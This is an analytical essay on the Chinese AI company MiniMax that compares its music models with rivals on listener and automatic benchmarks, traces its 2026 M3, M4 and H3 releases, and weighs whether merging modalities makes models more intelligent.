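A new song has no correct version to measure it against. For this reason *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) recommends asking listeners which of two songs they prefer. Artificial Analysis does this in its Music Arena, which works like its Speech Arena except that each model writes its own lyrics. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* reproduces the ranking for songs with vocals from around July 2026:

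| Place | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suno V5.5 | 1,170 |
| 2 | Mureka V8 | 1,137 |
| 3 | Qwen-Music (Alibaba) | 1,116 |
| 4 | Suno V5 | 1,095 |
| 5 | MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 1,094 |
| 6 | MiniMax Music 2.6 | 1,091 |
| 8 | Lyria 3 Pro (Google) | 1,082 |
| 10 | Eleven Music (ElevenLabs) | 1,022 |
| 13 | Udio v1.5 Allegro | 968 |

Given a margin of error of about seven points, MiniMax was level with Suno's previous model but clearly behind Suno's latest, which should win about 61% of comparisons with Music 2.5+. Music 2.5+ should beat Udio's model about 67% of the time. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) includes a snapshot with more votes, in which Music 2.5+ still scored 1,094. Music 2.6 did no better with these listeners, although Cover and better tempo control may still be useful.

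Alibaba also ran its own blind test with 50 people who make music professionally, three of whom judged each pair of songs. They preferred Qwen-Music to Music 2.5+ in 59.1% of votes and to Music 2.6 in 66.7%, compared with 55.4% against Suno V5 and 50.3% against Suno V5.5. Alibaba had an interest in Qwen-Music winning, but that does not obviously explain why MiniMax's models did worse than Suno's. An older MiniMax model, Music 2.0, had looked stronger against its contemporaries. *CMI-RewardBench*, published in March 2026, placed it between first and fourth in its rankings of songs, close to Suno V5.

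### Automatic scores for Music 3.0

Most of the published evidence on Music 3.0 comes from programs trained to predict how people would rate a song. The most useful comparison is in *YuE2* (2026), in which a group of universities and companies introduced its own open-weight model. The researchers gave each system 192 requests written by real users, about half in Chinese and half in English. They generated two songs for each request and kept the one with more accurate lyrics.

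| Model | Open weights | Musical quality (SongBench average) | Production quality | Errors in sung lyrics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka 9 | No | 6.94 | 8.02 | 11.7 |
| Suno V5 | No | 6.87 | 8.17 | 8.1 |
| YuE2 | Yes | 6.73 | 8.26 | 8.4 |
| Suno V6 | No | 6.56 | 8.13 | 7.6 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | No | 6.32 | 8.17 | 24.6 |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | Yes | 6.28 | 8.28 | 6.3 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Yes | 6.01 | 8.05 | 7.5 |

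Music 3.0 had the most accurate lyrics of the open models and better production quality than every version of Suno, but its score for musical quality was no higher than Music 2.6's. The gain in lyric accuracy over Music 2.6 may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers transcribed each Music 3.0 song four times and kept the best result, which they did not do for Music 2.6. Music 2.6 also had an error rate of only 6.4% in Alibaba's test, which used lyrics written by AI.

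Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Music 3.0 with Suno V5 and V5.5, Mureka V9 and StepFun's own model. Music 3.0 matched Suno on production quality but came last on six of SongBench's seven measures, including structure, which the global model is supposed to provide. It scored 6.32 on structure, while the others scored between 6.51 and 6.88. The design may still improve on what MiniMax had before, but these scores don't suggest that it put the company ahead.

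Automatic scores can also mislead. *YuE2* reports that the best of eight songs from its model scored well above Suno V6 for musical quality, yet expert listeners preferred Suno V6 by 59.3% to 31.6%. The listening test did not include MiniMax's models, so people might like Music 3.0 more or less than its automatic scores suggest.

### The licence

MiniMax published the weights as MiniMax-Music3 under its own community licence. According to AEmotionStudio's *MiniMax Music 3*, businesses may use the model commercially if their product prominently displays that name, but a service with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs separate permission. The licence also comes with an acceptable-use policy, according to *MiniMax Music3* (2026), another conversion of the weights.

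### Why build music models?

Yan does not seem to have given a reason for building music models in particular, which leaves only his general argument for full modality to explain them. MiniMax's account of the August 2024 partner day introduces abab-music-1 without giving a reason, and his later remarks about modalities refer to audio in general. MiniMax later released Music 3.0, when language models had become the company's priority.

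It fits music less well than speech, because very little intellectual work involves writing songs. Music could still become useful once MiniMax merges its models. A video model such as H3 has to produce soundtracks, and a team that already knows how to generate music might learn to do this sooner.

Yan's wish to serve ordinary people is a more direct reason. The announcement of Music 2.6 features a flamenco dancer, a lone game developer, a café owner and a woman preparing a birthday surprise for her mother, none of whom could easily have hired a composer. It is unclear whether many such people will pay, because the draft prospectus does not list music as a separate product.

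The argument for starting early looks weaker in music. Alibaba published its report on Qwen-Music in July 2026, nearly two years after abab-music-1, and by then Qwen-Music already ranked above both of MiniMax's models. StepFun published its report in September, and its model, trained on more than 100 million songs, also scored higher than MiniMax's models in preliminary arena results. MiniMax has not disclosed how much music it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether its earlier start gave it an advantage in data.

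## Merging the modalities and turning back to language models, 2026

MiniMax announced its first annual results as a listed company on 2 March 2026. By then its share price had more than tripled since January, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026). On the call with investors, Alex Yao of JPMorgan raised the main objection to full modality, asking whether competitors might reach it faster by mastering one modality before adding the others, and whether MiniMax's approach was slower and more burdensome.

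Yan said that people had been asking this since the company's first day. "The integration of multiple modalities is a fundamental prerequisite for continuously enhancing intelligence," he replied, according to Futu's machine-made transcript. His example was a Google image generator that combines understanding pictures with generating them. (The transcript has "Imagen Pro", but he may have meant Nano Banana Pro, which Google released in November 2025.) The improvement he described was in image generation, though, so the example is weak evidence for his claim about intelligence in general. It also doesn't answer Yao, because a company could build such a model after perfecting its language models.

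Yan then set out a plan in two phases. MiniMax had spent four years on the first, building a strong model in each modality separately. In the second, it would integrate the modalities as far as it could. The first results would be M3 and the third Hailuo video model, both due in the first half of 2026. Yan accepted that integration made research harder but thought the difficulty necessary. Wallstreetcn (2026) described the coming M3 as a "full-modal" model.

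### What MiniMax released

| Model | Date in 2026 | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 1 June | Text, images, video | Text |
| H3 | 31 July | Text, images, video, audio | Video with stereo sound |
| H3 Image | 11 November | Text, up to 16 images | Images |
| M4 | 3 December | Text, presumably images and video | Text |

M3 arrived on time, and MiniMax promoted it as the first open-weight model to combine advanced coding, a context of a million tokens and native multimodality, meaning that it was trained on several modalities together. It can process video or operate a desktop computer, but it responds in text, as ChatHub's *MiniMax M3* confirms. In January 2025 MiniMax had needed one model for text and another for images, so M3 merged some of the company's work on understanding, but none of its generators. MiniMax did not list sound among M3's inputs.

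MiniMax also calls M4 natively multimodal. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, about six times as many as MiniMax-Text-01, and uses 66 billion of them for each token. The company lists computer use among M4's strengths, which suggests that the model kept M3's ability to read a screen. But MiniMax's website puts M4 under language models and H3 under multimodal ones, and M4's most striking demonstration was in programming. Starting from an empty folder, M4 worked for 24 hours, used tools more than 4,000 times and wrote a web browser of about 120,000 lines.

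### From Hailuo to H3

MiniMax built its first generation of video models, Hailuo 01, from the ground up, then improved efficiency, data and scale in the second, Hailuo 02. Hailuo 2.3 followed in October 2025 with better character movement and more control over style. By the end of that year, users had generated more than 600 million videos with the company's models.

H3, the third generation, came out a month later than Yan had promised. Li (2026), in *MiniMax H3 pairs 2K video with native stereo audio*, dates the launch to 31 July. Earlier systems had separate models or modes for animating a photograph, copying a movement or editing a clip. MiniMax argued that these divisions limited how well a model could generalise, and trained H3 on all the tasks together from early on. A user can, for example, ask H3 to combine the camera movement from one video, the person from a photograph and the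 singing from a recording. MiniMax abandoned the Hailuo 02 design because it would have made such a general model too complicated.

The film studios had already sued MiniMax over Hailuo AI when H3 came out. H3's hosted service checks prompts and uploaded files, and may block material that infringes other people's rights. Someone who downloads H3's weights can run the model without that service, although the licence still restricts unlawful use.

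H3 Image is H3 trained further for still images. MiniMax says it can generate a 4,096 by 4,096 pixel image in under ten seconds. 罗 (2026), in *MiniMax H3-Image开源，10秒内生成4K图像*, presents it as a continuation of MiniMax's merging of modalities. In one respect it is the opposite of merging, because MiniMax turned a general model into a specialist. But if H3 Image benefits from what H3 learned about video, it also shows how merging could help.

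### How H3 generates sound with the picture

H3 generates a video's pictures and sound at once. The simplest method is to generate the pictures and then have a second model add the sound.

According to MiniMax's model card, the process starts with a hosted system called H3-Context-IR, which reads the request and any attached files and writes a detailed description of the clip, with separate parts for picture, background sound and music. In one example, a ten-second scene on the bridge of a starship, the description specifies a cut to the captain's face at 4.5 seconds, a deep boom as a fleet jumps to hyperspace, and a mournful French horn.

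H3 then converts everything into codes. One network encodes the text and helps interpret the images, while two autoencoders compress the pictures and sound. A Transformer with 33 billion parameters processes all the codes as one long sequence and generates the video and audio together by diffusion, refining both at each step. Finally, the autoencoders turn the finished codes into pictures and stereo sound.

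Most of the Transformer's layers use the same parameters for video and audio, so the developing sound and picture can influence each other at every step. If a door begins to close three seconds in, the network can time the slam to the moment it shuts. A model that adds sound afterwards can match it to the finished picture, but it cannot change the door's movement to suit a line of dialogue.

H3's visual signal is much larger than its audio signal. H3 compresses each side of the picture by a factor of 32, so a picture of 1,344 by 768 pixels becomes 42 × 24 = 1,008 visual tokens. It also compresses time by a factor of four, from 24 frames a second to six. A ten-second clip therefore needs 1,008 × 6 × 10, or about 60,000, visual tokens. The sound needs 40 codes a second for each of two channels, or 800 for the whole clip, which is just over 1% of the number for the picture.

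H3 also shows that MiniMax was still far from merging its own models. Its text encoder comes from Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, as does the base of Music 3.0. MiniMax planned to integrate abilities from its M series only in the next H generation. H3-Context-IR, which the company calls critical to quality, relies on several other models and is not included in the download.

### Two models, each with half of the definition

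None of these models meets Yan's definition of general intelligence, which requires many modalities as both input and output. H3 comes closest in the number of signals it handles, but it cannot answer a question in text or write a program. It can show a person speaking, but H3-Context-IR or the user must supply the words. M3 and M4 can reason about visual input but cannot generate images or speech.

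MiniMax reduced the number of separate models. M3 combined several kinds of understanding, and H3 can generate speech, sound effects and music along with its pictures. But Speech 2.8 and Music 3.0 remained separate products, and understanding and generation were still mostly split between the M and H series. This was a step towards merging the modalities, but a smaller one than the "full-modal" M3 that Wallstreetcn had led readers to expect.

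### The partner day of December 2026

On 6 December, three days after M4's release, Yan told MiniMax's partners that M3 had been "very bad" (*feichang bu hao*). 陈 (2026) reports in *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利* that Yan explained that only one department had been working on language models while the company was making M3. He said the whole company should have been working on them, because "we are first of all a large-model company."

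According to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), Yan said the whole company had pursued the single goal of pushing intelligence towards the frontier for the past five months. MiniMax had changed how it divided its work and used its computers, and had rebuilt its training systems. He thought M4 was probably the best model in China, but said colleagues gave it only 50 points.

In these reports, Yan criticises the way the company divided its work and does not blame speech, music or video for M3's failure. 凤凰网's reporter makes the link to full modality, writing that the H and M series had left MiniMax working on several lines at once and that M3's failure made it narrow its aims. This is a natural inference, because if one department was making language models, many of the company's other researchers were presumably making something else.

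But MiniMax was also working on speech, music and video when it released two earlier language models, M2 and M2.5. Yan said in March that M2 was the first Chinese model to handle more than 50 billion tokens in a day on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. M2.5 set a record on a well-known coding test in February. Breadth alone therefore cannot explain why M3 disappointed, though it may have become a greater disadvantage as language models grew larger and needed more of the company's people and computers.

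M4 doesn't clearly show the effect of the reorganisation either, because MiniMax made other changes that a company with a narrower range of products could also have made. Yan said that M4's design began about a year earlier, before M3 came out, and that MiniMax had spent the year rebuilding about 80% of its infrastructure. The news site The Paper reports that he also said Chinese models had not improved faster because the base models were too small and developers could do more with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. MiniMax finished M4's initial training two months before the release and used the extra time for reinforcement learning. That stage used 20% as much computing power as the initial training and included 28 specialist models in different fields, whose abilities MiniMax then combined in one model.

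MiniMax also released music and visual models during the five months of the single goal, which began in early July. Music 3.0 came out on 16 July and H3 on 31 July, although MiniMax had probably done most of the work on them earlier. H3 Image came out in November, well within the period. Yan may have meant that language models had priority for staff and computing power, or he may have counted some of the visual work as part of the same goal.

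The company turned back to language models just as H3, one of its generators, was doing especially well. Yan said that people had downloaded H3 more than 200 million times in four months, and 26 times a second over the last 30 days. (凤凰网 gives two months for the total, but the model had been out for four.)

### A window onto the language model

Yan also gave a new account of how the modalities fit together, calling the next generation of video models the "visual expression layer" of intelligence. He compared a language model to a black box full of knowledge and reasoning, which people can reach only by typing. In his comparison, a diffusion transformer, the kind of network H3 uses, would open a window in the box, letting people see and handle what is inside. Securities Times reports that he described it as a visual tool that can interact with a language model.

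Suppose a student asks how a gearbox works. In Yan's view, the language model would work out the explanation and the video model would show a gearbox that the student could turn by hand. A single merged model could also draw the gears for its own use and, if the drawing showed two of them turning the wrong way, correct its explanation before the student saw anything.

The two designs can overlap, since a language model could also inspect a separate video model's output. But the reasons for combining modalities differ. In March, Yan said that merging was necessary to make models more intelligent. A visual expression layer mainly makes an intelligent model easier to use, and it would be worth building even if it didn't improve the model's reasoning. That purpose is closer to Yan's wish to serve ordinary people than to his claim about intelligence.

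The change was gradual. When MiniMax launched H3 in July, it wrote that multimodal intelligence should be "deeply grounded in language". H3-Context-IR already works roughly this way, because other models interpret the request and put it into words before H3 generates anything.

Yan predicted that generation would become interactive and immediate, perhaps within months. Speed alone may not be the main obstacle. vLLM's guide to running the model, *MiniMax H3*, lists a faster version that produces a 15-second clip in 10.8 seconds on eight Nvidia B300 processors. That version delivers the clip all at once, but a student turning a gear would expect the picture to respond in a fraction of a second and to stay consistent for much longer than H3's 15-second limit.

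### Does merging make models more intelligent?

The benefits of understanding more modalities are clear, but it is harder to show that learning to generate images, video or sound improves a model's reasoning.

The leading American companies' models suggest that, so far, a model can reach the frontier without generating much besides text. Anthropic's Claude models can read images but essentially generate only text, while Google's models also generate images, video, speech and music. When Yan explained why M4 had to be so large, he called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the strongest model in the world at the time. 凤凰网 describes the month before M4 as one in which Claude improved on its own previous best and Google's Gemini regained the lead.

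The comparison weakens Yan's claim that merging is a prerequisite, but merging could still be useful. The two companies differ in their data, computing power and methods, so Google might have done worse without its other generators. Google also sells several of these generators as separate models, and a music model that shares nothing with Gemini cannot improve Gemini's reasoning.

In *Let's Think in Multimodality*, Gu illustrates why it might be. People often find the direction of the force on an electric charge by sketching an arrow for each attraction or repulsion. Describing the arrows in words is slower and makes mistakes more likely. Gu's project, ThinkMorph, is an attempt to let a model reason in images as well as text. A similar argument applies to video. To predict what happens when a cup slides off a table, a model has to learn something about how objects move.

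Merging also creates difficulties. MiniMax wrote that the right mixture of data and tasks was "key" to H3, which implies that a poor mixture makes a model worse. The company had to handle understanding and generation separately during training because they placed such different demands on its computers. It also estimated that each generation of its video models was ten times as complex to build as the one before.

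In *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether H3 could combine the signals it accepts. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore, Fudan University and Tencent, prepared 517 tasks in which the written request left out something essential. H3 had to infer the missing information from images, video or sound and show the answer in the video it generated. In one task, H3 receives a picture of three cups made of different materials and a recording of one hitting the floor, and its video should show that cup falling. In another, a ball rolls into the road, and a car should stop in case a child follows.

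Human judges found that H3 succeeded in 41.97% of the tasks. It did best at continuing a video sensibly (56.00%) and worst at using sound to resolve ambiguities in a picture (27.40%). Someone who ignored the recording and guessed among three cups would be right a third of the time, although a video could also fail for other reasons. H3 can generate sound and picture together, but it often fails to use one to interpret the other.

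This measures how well H3 reasons across modalities, not whether merging them improved its reasoning. To test that, researchers would need to train two models with the same computing power and the same data for understanding, teach only one of them to generate as well, and give both the same reasoning tests. If the model that could also generate images or videos did better on text-only problems, that would strongly support what Yan told Yao in March.
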